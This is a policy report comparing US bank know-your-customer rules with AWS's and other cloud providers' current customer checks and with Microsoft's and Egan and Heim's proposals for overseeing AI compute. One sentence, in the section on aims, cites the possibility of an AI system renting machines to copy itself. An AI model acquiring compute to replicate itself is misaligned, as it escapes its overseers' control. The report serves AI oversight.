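# Customer checks at cloud providers today and the know-your-customer duties proposed for AI

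## What know-your-customer means, in banking and in cloud computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a business to establish who its customers are, judge the risk each of them poses, watch how they use the service and report certain conduct to the government. These duties come from banking, where they are meant to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money anonymously. Since 2023, Microsoft, academic researchers, legislators and the US Commerce Department have proposed similar duties for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, because many developers of large AI models work on rented machines. Cloud providers already do some customer checks for payment, fraud, sanctions and abuse, so how much a KYC duty would change depends on which parts of KYC it includes.

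### Renting computing power

A cloud provider owns data centers full of computers and sells access to them over the internet. The customer opens an account, chooses how many machines it wants and of what type, and pays for the time it uses them. Renting out processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their choice is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider of a cloud service such as online email supplies the program and knows what it does, but an IaaS provider doesn't need to know what its customers' programs compute. That lack of visibility suits customers with confidential work, but makes it harder for the provider to act as a gatekeeper.

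AI developers rent computing power largely because of cost. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that AI work needs so much computing that most developers cannot practically build and run their own data centers. They also note that a provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export or control what its new owner does with it.

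Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training produces an AI model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. One continuous computation of this kind is called a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A provider can estimate the total from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran and the operations each chip performs per second, with a discount for idle time. According to Egan and Heim, the amount of computing used for training grew 55 million-fold between 2010 and the time they wrote.

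### The bank model, part by part

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for US banks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress extended in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the detailed rules, which the government publishes online in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The rules include several KYC checks with different triggers and standards of proof, and a business could perform some without the others.

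One rule in the eCFR's *Anti-money laundering program requirements for banks* covers both identifying a customer and verifying the identity. Regulators call it the customer identification program rule, a name the Commerce Department reused in 2024 for the procedure it proposed for foreign cloud customers. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth. At this stage the bank has only the customer's word for these details. The identification number is a taxpayer number for US customers, while foreign customers may give a passport number instead.

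The bank must then verify the customer's identity, which it may do within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can examine documents, such as a passport or a company's certified articles of incorporation, compare the customer's details with a credit bureau or public database, or both. The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Its written procedures should set out what happens if it cannot, covering when it will refuse the account, what the customer may do in the meantime and when it will close an account already open. The same rule requires the bank to check customers against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. A bank may rely on another institution's checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies every year, under contract, that it runs its own anti-money-laundering program.

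A company can pass all of this and still hide the people behind it. A separate rule, the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, therefore covers beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer company. The bank must identify anyone who holds 25 percent or more of the company and one person who runs it. It must verify that these people are who they claim to be, but it may take the company's word that they are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this.

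The ownership duty is also the newest part of the model, and it is changing. Banks had no obligation to know their customers' owners before May 2018, according to FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of February 13 that loosens the duty. Before the order, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. Now it must do so only for the first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures require it. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports. The proposal is stricter in one way, because banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number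 in place of an owner's Social Security number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (2026), a bank regulator, welcomed the proposal in a statement in which its chairman praised the flexibility for banks to focus on the greatest threats. Anyone who wants to hold cloud providers to the banks' ownership duty should specify which version they mean.

A third rule, the anti-money-laundering program rule, requires a bank to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, use that understanding to build a risk profile, and monitor the account. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016) describes the profile as a baseline against which the bank assesses later activity. For example, daily cash deposits would be ordinary for a grocery but unusual for a software consultancy. FinCEN proposed a rewrite of the program rule in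 April 2026 in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (Federal Register, 2026), but the existing rule was still in effect that August.

A bank must tell the government about suspicious transactions that its monitoring finds. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a suspicious activity report for a transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or the transaction serves to disguise such money, that the customer is evading the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer. The bank must file the report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect at that point. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability for making one.

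All of these rules require banks to keep records, usually for five years. A bank must keep identifying information for five years after the account closes, notes on how it verified that information for five years after making them, and a suspicious activity report for five years after filing it.

The model took a long time to work even in banking. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports. Customers also evaded the requirement that banks report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day by splitting larger sums across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, a figure from LexisNexis Risk Solutions,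 which sells compliance services.

### What a bank sees and a cloud provider does not

In an interview with the trade magazine Technology Record (2023), Microsoft suggested applying the banking model to AI and described that model as verifying identities, establishing risk profiles and monitoring transactions. Identity verification transfers to the cloud fairly easily, because a company has the same name, registration and owners whether it opens a bank account or rents a server. Egan and Heim expect most customers to have the documents at hand because their banks have already asked for them.

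Monitoring is harder to carry over from banking to cloud computing, because payments come with identifying information. For a transfer of $3,000 or more, the eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks* requires the sender's bank to keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date and the identity of the recipient's bank, along with the recipient's name if the payment order includes it. Under the "travel rule", which FinCEN's *Funds “Travel” Regulations* (2010) explains, each institution must pass these details to the next one along with the money, so even an intermediary bank that has never dealt with the sender receives the sender's name.

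A cloud provider has much weaker evidence of a customer's purpose than a bank clerk reading a payment order. The provider knows which chips the customer ordered, how they are connected and how many hours they ran. It does not ordinarily see the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Providers can ask what the machines are for, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is difficult to verify, since training and inference both keep large numbers of chips busy. As a starting point, they suggest judging the purpose from the type of cluster, its networking and the chip-hours, which tend to differ between the two jobs. This might work often enough to be useful, but the evidence is indirect.

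Intermediaries widen the gap. Suppose a money transmitter pools five customers' payments and sends them through a bank. The bank may list the transmitter as the sender, but the transmitter must still pass its customers' details to the receiving institution. A cloud reseller, which buys capacity and sells it on under its own account relationship, is in much the same position. But a workload running on a rented machine doesn't identify the end customer to the provider, which learns the customer's name only if the reseller discloses it.

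### Three aims that call for different checks

Proposals for KYC in the cloud have at least three aims, sometimes in the same document. The simplest is to stop cyberattacks launched from rented servers. An attacker can rent a server, perhaps the cheapest available, for a few days under a false name, attack from it and disappear. Investigators then want the attacker's real name and records.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but when Egan and Heim wrote a year later, a Chinese company could still use the same chips through the cloud without formal oversight. The remote-access rule, a US interim final rule, has been in force since November 19, 2026. Above a set amount of computing power, it requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

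Customer checks could also help governments oversee dangerous AI models, whoever builds them. Egan and Heim want providers to identify customers whose computing passes a FLOP threshold, set initially at about the level of the leading models of the day. The government would then know who is working at that scale and have a point at which to apply any later safety rules. Egan and Heim accept that this would miss smaller models, including some that already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A more unusual reason they give for checking identity is to make sure that the customer is a legal entity and not an AI system acquiring machines on which to copy itself.

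If a company registered in Singapore rents several thousand AI chips for three months, a provider worried about cyberattacks needs to know that the company exists, that the person who opened the account works for it and that the payment method is genuine. It would want the same assurance from someone renting one small server. Those answers may not help with export control, for which the provider must find out where the company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. A director's valid passport does not establish that. Applying the bank ownership rule might not establish it either, because that rule is meant to identify people, while the remote-access rule depends on a company's location. For model oversight, the headquarters matters much less. The provider has to establish whether the chips are training a model and how many FLOP the run will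 take, and it would have to ask a wholly American start-up the same questions.

Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements serves both the second and third aims. Whether a customer has directors with ties to a country of concern, or sends heavy data traffic to one, is relevant to export control. A request for far more computing power than the leading models need is relevant mainly to oversight of models. A government that adopted the whole list for only one of these aims would make providers collect a good deal of information that the aim does not require.

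### The duties to compare

Seven duties cover most of what has been proposed for cloud providers. This report treats screening as part of identity. Monitoring is a separate duty in banking, but here it falls under purpose and training runs, because those are what a provider would monitor.

| Duty | What it asks of a cloud provider | Nearest US bank rule (title 31, Code of Federal Regulations) |
|---|---|---|
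| Identity | Collect the customer's details, verify them and screen the name | Customer identification program, § 1020.220 |
| Ownership | Find the beneficial owners, the ultimate parent or both | Beneficial ownership, § 1010.230, which covers people only |
| Purpose | Learn what the customer wants the machines for, and notice if the use changes | Risk profile and monitoring, § 1020.210 |
| Training runs | Recognize when a customer trains a large model, and estimate its size in FLOP | None |
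| Reporting | Tell the government about certain customers or conduct | Suspicious activity reports, § 1020.320 |
| Records | Keep the evidence of these checks for a set period | Five years, under §§ 1020.220, 1010.230 and 1020.320 |
| Refusal of service | Turn a customer away, or cut it off | Procedures for failed verification, § 1020.220 |

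## What cloud providers already check

In 2021, the Commerce Department asked how cloud providers check new customers. According to the department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), commenters replied that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account but normally require an email address and a payment method.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), publishes its standard contract and signup instructions, so an outsider can follow its checks from a first account to a large order. Other providers may ask for more or less at any stage. AWS's documents describe its procedures but don't measure how well they work.

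Most of AWS's checks protect it against fraud and unpaid bills. A smaller number exist because of laws, mainly those on sanctions and export controls.

| Check | What AWS obtains | Verified or only recorded | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | The customer's own entries | Recorded; verified in India | Billing; legal duty in India |
| Phone number | A number that receives a code | Verified | Fraud and account security |
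| Payment method | A card or other means of payment | Verified as working | Fraud and unpaid bills |
| Sanctions status | A promise covering the customer and its owners | Recorded | Sanctions and export-control law |
| Quota for AI chips | The amount requested, sometimes with a reason | Recorded | Rationing machines and limiting losses |
| Conduct | Evidence of a breach, fraud or security risk | Examined when a problem comes to light | Self-protection and legal liability |

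AWS doesn't state a reason for every check, so some of the reasons in the last column are inferred from how the checks work. AWS's acceptable use policy, which every customer promises to follow, is the closest thing to a voluntary safety measure. None of the checks in the table depends on whether the customer is building a large AI model.

### Opening an account

A hobbyist with a bank card can open an AWS account in one sitting. According to AWS's signup instructions, the applicant enters an email address, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The applicant then adds a payment method and billing address, gives a phone number and enters a code that AWS sends to it. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

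AWS calls the phone step "identity verification" and also uses the number to confirm who owns the account. The code proves that the applicant can receive calls or messages on that number, but it doesn't prove the applicant's name, so in KYC terms AWS has verified a phone number and collected a name. Activation within a few minutes also leaves little time for anyone to examine documents. AWS does ask some applicants for additional information, and it advises those whose activation is delayed to look for emails requesting it.

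A business goes through the same steps. The employee who accepts the agreement declares that they have authority to bind the company, and AWS records the declaration. AWS recommends that companies register a shared address, such as one for all IT administrators, so that they keep access when an employee leaves. As a result, the main email address on a business account may not identify a particular person.

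AWS has a commercial reason to check the payment method. Under its customer agreement (AWS, 2026, last updated June 1), it normally bills monthly, so a customer can run machines for weeks before paying. AWS may bill more often if it reasonably suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment.

A successful card check also gives AWS weak, indirect assurance of a customer's identity, since the bank that issued the card has probably verified the cardholder. But the card may be stolen or belong to a friend, and the payment doesn't come with the certification a bank needs before relying on another institution's checks.

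The agreement also doesn't limit each person to one account. It generally allows one account per email address, and most people can create as many addresses as they like. Customers may not use the service in a way intended to get around quotas, but to enforce this AWS would have to notice that several accounts belonged to the same customer. A shared card or phone number would help, but someone who used different ones would be harder to catch.

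The Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that foreign attackers have used rented US machines for espionage and data theft, and can quickly move to replacement machines afterward. This suggests that ordinary signup checks don't stop a determined attacker. But the department was making the case for a new rule and described the problem in general terms, so its account doesn't show how often a false identity gets through at AWS or any other provider.

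### Document checks in India

The hobbyist would face a stricter check if their address were in India. Under rules from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, AWS must collect and validate a customer's identity before granting access. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* sets out the procedure. An individual can use a tax card, voter card or driving license, and a business can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the document matches the name on the account.

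Existing customers also need to pass the check to keep their access. A customer who later changes the name or document used for verification has to verify again.

AWS also asks Indian customers to select a primary purpose for the account and a type of ownership. A company also names a "key managerial person", such as a director or head of operations. These questions resemble the purpose and ownership duties in banking but are much less demanding. The ownership type is a category, such as company or partnership, and doesn't identify the owners. The verification AWS describes covers the document and the name on it, but not the stated purpose or the manager.

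India's rule also reaches smaller providers. CERT-In's directions of April 28, 2022 require data centers and cloud providers, among others, to keep validated names, addresses and contact details for their subscribers. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, cites the directions in its *International Customer Validation Process FAQs*. The FAQs describe an older version of its procedure, in which E2E asked individuals for a copy of an identity document and proof of address, such as a utility bill no more than two months old.

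E2E Networks now relies more on automated checks. According to its *Customer validation*, a new account can't create anything until E2E has checked the identity of the person who signed up. Indian customers can use Aadhaar, the national identity number, by confirming a code sent to the phone linked to that number. Foreign customers submit a passport, driving license or national identity card and a matching selfie through the payment company Stripe.

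AWS applies the Indian requirement based on the address the customer gives, while E2E also asks foreign customers for documents. E2E's process is easier for Indian organizations that have given their sales-tax number. They can complete the setup by making a payment of any amount. The tax number ties the account to a registered business, but the payment does little to identify the employee who opened it.

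These procedures show that a large cloud provider can build document checks into online signup. How well the checks work is unclear from the procedures, because both companies wrote them as instructions for customers and don't say in them how many forged or borrowed documents they catch.

AWS also has a more thorough process for some companies that sell through AWS Marketplace, its online store for other firms' products. AWS says these sellers provide business documents and have key individuals registered and verified. If a seller later changes its details, the new review can take up to seven business days. AWS thus already has staff and procedures for checking the people behind a company, but a customer who only wants to rent a machine doesn't go through this process. A similar check for these customers could mean waiting days instead of a few minutes.

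### Getting access to GPUs

Opening an account doesn't necessarily give the customer access to AI chips. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. AWS sets a limit, called a quota, on how many GPU machines an account can run. Each quota applies to a family of machines in one region, the geographical area where the data centers are.

The quota may be zero for new customers. A respondent in *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, says that new accounts start with a quota of zero for P-type machines, which have AWS's more powerful GPUs, and that the quota grows with use. TU Delft, a Dutch university that helps its researchers use the cloud, describes a zero quota for two other GPU families. These are reports from users who ran into the limit, not statements of AWS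 policy.

A start-up that wants 64 GPUs must therefore ask for a higher quota. The request is in virtual processors (vCPUs), the units of ordinary computing power that come with each machine. In AWS's example, a small GPU machine uses four vCPUs, so a quota of eight would let the customer run two. The start-up would need 256 vCPUs for 64 such machines, and AWS recommends adding a buffer of 10 to 30 percent, for a request of between 282 and 333.

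That number is a poor guide to how much AI computing the start-up will have. Machines differ in their ratio of vCPUs to GPUs, and a GPU in one family may be many times faster than one in another. A regulator interested in FLOP or total processing performance (the export-control measure of chip speed) would also need to know the exact machine type.

Requesting a quota increase can confuse even an honest customer. Jamison's (2026) *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* gives start-ups instructions for an AI assistant that finds the right quota and prepares the request. AWS has separate quotas for machines rented on demand, for spare capacity and for blocks of reserved time, and its managed AI service, SageMaker, has its own. Jamison wrote the tool for an AWS competition and had some incentive to emphasize the difficulty. Still, the tool is meant to help customers choose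 the right category and calculate the right number, and Jamison does not mention customers having to prove who they are.

Users report that AWS approves small quota increases automatically and reviews larger ones. During a review, AWS may ask what the machines are for and may refuse the request if the answer is unclear. In TU Delft's experience, AWS usually handles a request in less than one working day, although the procedure varies by type of quota.

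This review is the nearest equivalent to the purpose duty in the banking model. The start-up might have to write a few sentences about the model it plans to train. AWS could compare that explanation with the size of the order and the age of the account, but a reviewer who has less than a day is unlikely to investigate much further. Unlike a safety rule, the check is meant to limit the provider's losses. GPUs are expensive and often scarce, and a new customer with a stolen card can quickly run up a large bill. A quota limits that loss whether or not the customer is training a dangerous model.

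### A contract for 10,000 GPUs

A company that wants 10,000 GPUs would normally negotiate with the provider. Terms that a customer adds in an order form or questionnaire don't bind AWS under its standard agreement, so a buyer with special requirements needs a separate deal.

A cloud provider has good reason to look closely at a customer seeking a large contract. It may have to reserve machines for months, or buy new ones, and would lose a great deal if the customer couldn't pay. Financial accounts and a credit check would address that risk, but they wouldn't necessarily identify the company's owners, because a subsidiary can have plenty of money without disclosing where it came from. A larger contract therefore doesn't always bring a full know-your-customer (KYC) check.

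Outsiders can't easily find out what these contracts contain. AWS's standard agreement forbids customers from communicating publicly about the agreement or their use of the service, so a large customer might need AWS's permission to describe the questions it had to answer.

Sanctions law applies to orders of any size. It forbids US companies to deal with people and companies on government lists, or with companies at least half owned by those on the lists. Under the standard agreement, each customer declares that neither it, nor its financial institutions, nor any party that owns or controls them is under sanctions or on a list of restricted parties. These lists include those of the United Nations, the European Union and the US Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions.

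A hobbyist and a company with 50 subsidiaries can both make this declaration by clicking "I Accept" when they sign up online. The customer doesn't have to name its owners. AWS may separately screen names against the lists, and it has a strong legal incentive to do so, but the agreement doesn't describe that process. The declaration itself rests on the customer's word, though AWS can end the contract if it turns out to be false.

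The declaration also leaves a gap for export control. Suppose the customer is registered in Singapore and its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. If neither company is on a list or has an owner on one, the customer can truthfully make the declaration. Yet the parent's location is what matters under the remote-access rule. The AWS agreement commits both sides to comply with export-control law and makes the customer solely responsible for compliance in how it uses the service. But a private contract can't relieve AWS of its own legal duties. For an order of 10,000 GPUs, a provider would be unwise to rely on the standard declaration alone.

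AWS's customers may also have end users of their own, such as the people who use an app that runs on AWS's machines. The customer is responsible for what these users do, and AWS normally has no direct relationship with them. AWS's standard agreement bans resale, but resale does take place under other arrangements. The Commerce Department warned in 2024 that foreign resellers of US cloud services might not track their customers' identities, which would make it harder for investigators to obtain a name even with a legal order.

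### Conditions from chip sellers

Many smaller cloud companies are "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. They depend on Nvidia and the companies that sell its products, and in November 2026 these suppliers reportedly began placing conditions on whom neoclouds could serve.

*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story of November 3 that Nvidia was telling data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms. A stricter condition came after the remote-access rule took effect. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report of November 26 that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they wouldn't supply any that provided capacity to Chinese firms.

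If the reports are right, a neocloud now has a commercial reason to find out where its customers come from, even when the law would let it serve them. It would have to classify every customer as Chinese or non-Chinese to stay under a 49 percent limit, and be confident that it hadn't missed any Chinese firms to meet a complete ban. Both depend on what counts as a Chinese firm. A billing address would be weak evidence, because a company billed in Singapore could have a parent in Shenzhen.

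In a public statement on November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets chip owners verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment.

These measures should help against smuggling. They're less useful for checking renters, because a chip can stay in the right building in Malaysia while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Nvidia said it was implementing the remote-access rule worldwide and would work with the industry on compliance. This public commitment comes from the most important supplier in the market, but it doesn't specify what evidence a neocloud must obtain from each customer.

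### Suspension after a problem

AWS's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer's access immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could expose AWS to liability or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend access for non-payment, bankruptcy or any material breach of the agreement. It can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or a government request.

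AWS therefore already has the legal power to refuse a suspicious customer. A KYC law could require it to use that power and specify when. At present, AWS has considerable discretion. If the hobbyist's machine starts attacking other computers, AWS can shut it off, or it can give the hobbyist a chance to fix the problem, which would be reasonable if an intruder had taken over the account.

Learning that something is wrong is harder. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law. An outside complaint, unusual network traffic or an unpaid bill could alert AWS without anyone reading the customer's files. But a company that pays on time and attacks no one could train a model on 10,000 GPUs without producing any of these signals.

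An AWS customer that learns of a violation by one of its end users must immediately suspend that user, and AWS can suspend the user too. This works reasonably well if the customer keeps track of its users and wants to cooperate, but it offers much less protection if the customer is deliberately hiding them.

AWS's promises on disclosure also differ from the banking model. AWS says it won't give customers' content to a government unless it must to comply with the law or a binding order, and that it will notify the customer of the demand unless the law forbids this. A bank reports without being asked and without telling the customer. A law requiring cloud providers to report certain customers would fit within AWS's exception for legal duties, so AWS wouldn't necessarily have to rewrite its contract. But disclosure, which the agreement now treats as an exception, would become a routine duty.

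### What the billing records contain

AWS's customer agreement treats account information separately from content, so AWS can keep it despite the restrictions on reading content. Even without a special safety check, a provider has the customer's payment method and billing address, and it has to know which machines the customer rented, for how long and in which region to send a correct bill. It may also ask for information to determine which taxes apply.

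The three customers are easy to tell apart in the records. The hobbyist would use 48 GPU-hours by renting one GPU for a 48-hour weekend. The start-up would use 46,080 by running 64 GPUs for 30 days, and the company with 10,000 GPUs would use 21.6 million in 90 days. These totals and the chip type are enough to roughly estimate the amount of computation in FLOP.

Billing records show less about the people involved. The region in an AWS billing record shows where the machines are, but the person controlling them may be on another continent. A payment from a Singapore bank suggests a connection with Singapore, but a Chinese company can open a bank account there for its local subsidiary. A tax number can confirm that the subsidiary exists, but it doesn't show who controls it.

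## Microsoft's 2023 proposal and the academic and legislative schemes

A provider's billing records show roughly how much computing each customer uses, but US law long let providers decide what to do with that information. When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Microsoft had proposed changing this in May of that year. Egan and Heim followed with their own scheme, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that included customer checks, but the governor vetoed it. The schemes differ in which companies must check, which customers they must check, and what the government learns.

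### Know your cloud, customer and content

Microsoft published the policy paper *Governing AI* on May 25, 2023, with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's president. Customer checks take up only a small part of the paper. They belong to a larger plan for a new government agency to license the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them.

The paper sorts AI technology into three layers and gives each its own legal duties. Applications are at the top, and Microsoft thought existing law would mostly be enough for them. For example, a ban on discrimination in lending still applies when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. Below the applications are the models and then the data centers, and Microsoft wanted new law for both. Microsoft's work with OpenAI involves all three layers. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, which Microsoft had built near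 Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use. Other companies can build applications on GPT-4 by sending it requests through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, without running the model themselves.

Microsoft called its set of duties "KY3C", for know your cloud, know your customer and know your content. Of these, only "know your customer" is a customer check in the banking sense.

"Know your cloud" would require the developer of a powerful model to build and run it in a licensed data center, so the customer would be checking the supplier. "Know your content" would require a label or other mark on AI-generated content, such as a video, so that the public could tell it from a recording of real events.

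The paper uses "know your customer" for two kinds of customer. The first is someone who uses a finished model. In the foreword, Smith gives the duty to whichever company deals directly with this customer, which might be the model's developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. That company should know who is accessing the model, for example where the use is sensitive. The detailed proposal repeats this for the operator of the data center where the model runs. The second kind of customer, which appears later in the detailed proposal, is a company renting chips. The proposal says that data-center operators' customer checks could reassure regulators that developers hold the licenses they need, and it suggests that operators report computing use that looks like a large training run.

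Checking who uses a model and checking who rents the chips would be very different in practice. Suppose a software company builds a tool for hospitals on GPT-4 and reaches the model through Azure. Microsoft would have to identify the software company as the model's user and perhaps ask what the tool does, while the software company might have to identify its hospitals. There could be thousands of such customers, most of them using very little computing. For the check on chip renters, Microsoft would look to its Iowa supercomputer, where the only customer is OpenAI. Microsoft already knows who OpenAI is, so it would mainly need to check how much OpenAI computes and whether it has a license to do so.

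Microsoft conceded that the details needed more thought, especially who should collect and keep which customer data, and people interpreted the proposal in different ways. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) described a KYC framework for companies that develop advanced AI, which would put the duty on OpenAI more than on its cloud provider. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, published a month after the blueprint, Smith offered to help Microsoft's customers apply KYC principles themselves through a newly announced support program. He also noted that the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, contained no express KYC duty, though he thought such checks would be key to meeting its obligations.

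### A license for the data center

Under Microsoft's proposal, licensing would have made the customer checks legally binding. A developer would have needed a license to build or deploy a highly capable model, and the data center operator would have needed one too.

Microsoft wanted to define highly capable models at first by the amount of computing used to train them. It expected this measure to become less useful as better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so it wanted to move "in short order" to a threshold based on what a model can do in areas that matter for safety and security. A capability threshold might identify dangerous models better, but it would make the cloud operator's job harder. An operator can estimate the amount of computing from its billing records, but it can't use them to tell whether a model has become good at designing pathogens,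 and nobody can fully test a model before the training run has produced it. The operator would therefore depend on what the developer or the regulator told it.

A licensed developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, have internal and outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterward. The operator's license would depend on its cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and potentially on export-control compliance. Once licensed, the operator would exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and check customers in certain cases. It could also help enforce export controls as they developed. If the data center ran AI that controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the operator would need to be able to intervene when the application's own safety measures failed.

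Together these duties could give the regulator two reports of the same training run. A company planning to train a model on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would have to notify the regulator in advance as a condition of its license, and the data-center operator might separately report that one customer was computing on that scale. If the operator's report had no matching notice from a developer, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Microsoft doesn't describe this comparison, but it's probably the most useful purpose of the operator's report, since an honest developer would already have told the regulator about the run.

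Microsoft's proposal is very loose as a draft for a law. Microsoft called reporting large training runs "one possible approach". The passage on data centers gives no number for what counts as large and no deadline for reporting. It doesn't specify whether the operator should let the run continue while the regulator investigates. It also includes no duty to find out who owns the customer, although ownership is central to the export controls that the operator might have to help enforce.

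A US license would also do little about a copy of a model running in a foreign data center. Microsoft pointed out that running a finished model doesn't take the same highly specialized infrastructure as building one, and that GPT-4 already ran in several countries. It called moving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from one country to another "trivial". Microsoft's answer was international cooperation, and in his June 2023 piece Smith proposed that a voluntary code for the G7 countries include licensing for highly capable models and obligations for AI infrastructure.

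### Egan and Heim's threshold scheme

Egan and Heim cite Microsoft's proposal as a forerunner, but their scheme relies on a cloud provider's existing relationship with its customer rather than on licensing the model or the data center. The provider would gather information on customers above a computing threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matches a profile the government has defined as high risk. The government could also require the provider to deny access to an entity of concern.

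In Egan and Heim's scheme, the customer is always someone renting computing power to develop AI, which removes the ambiguity in Microsoft's version. The scheme excludes the large-scale running of finished models, though Egan and Heim acknowledge that governments may want to oversee it later.

They would define the threshold as a total number of operations and have the government reassess it periodically, in close consultation with industry, because training keeps becoming more efficient and a fixed number would gradually stop covering models it was meant to cover. Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure that President Biden's executive order on AI adopted about ten days after their paper appeared. A model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would be above it. If a new technique halved the computing needed, a developer could train an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the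 provider would have no reason to check that customer. The government could lower the threshold, but the scheme would then cover more customers doing ordinary work.

A customer could also try to stay under the threshold by dividing its computing among several providers, so that each sees only an unremarkable order. Bank customers do much the same when they split up cash deposits, although splitting a single training run is harder because the chips need to exchange data constantly. Egan and Heim want providers to work with each other and with the government to prevent evasion. Because cloud providers are competitors, Egan and Heim also ask the government to publish guidance on what information the companies can share under antitrust law.

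Providers would report to the Commerce Department, where Egan and Heim want the government to build a team that can design, run and enforce the scheme. A bank has to decide for itself whether a transaction is suspicious, whereas a cloud provider would compare its customers with profiles written by the government. This should make reports more consistent and spare providers some difficult judgments. But the profiles would also help evaders who learned what they contained, so the government would have to update them fairly often.

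Records would be useful even when no customer matched a profile. In 2023, seven leading US AI companies promised the White House to follow certain safety and security standards. Egan and Heim point out that nobody could enforce those promises and suggest that oversight of computing would let the government check whether the companies kept them.

#### Why not simply ban Chinese customers?

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that it would reduce the market share of US cloud companies and the US hardware they use, while China focused on building its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They preferred to bar companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List from renting computing power above the threshold.

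They argued that many small shipments of exported chips can end up in one large cluster that the United States can neither see nor switch off, whereas a cloud provider can cut off its customer.

This argument is good while a training run is in progress but much weaker afterward, because cutting off a customer doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded. The provider therefore has to recognize the customer before or during the run. Banks have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction, and a customer with enough chips could finish a large run in that time. Any reporting duty meant to prevent a dangerous model from being trained would need a shorter deadline or a check before service begins.

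The remote-access rule of November 2026 falls between a blanket ban and Egan and Heim's proposal. Like their proposal, it applies above a set amount of computing power. But whether it applies also depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it covers even Chinese companies that aren't on any list.

#### Companies with their own chips, and other countries

Egan and Heim use "compute provider" mostly for cloud companies, but they allow a wider meaning. Large technology companies train models on their own machines and have no outside provider to check them. This hardly matters for export control, since the United States isn't trying to keep its chips from those companies, but it's a serious gap in the oversight of dangerous models, because the scheme wouldn't cover some of the most capable developers at all. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor and record their own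 use, and call for more research on the idea. Such monitoring would be useful, but it would amount to self-reporting.

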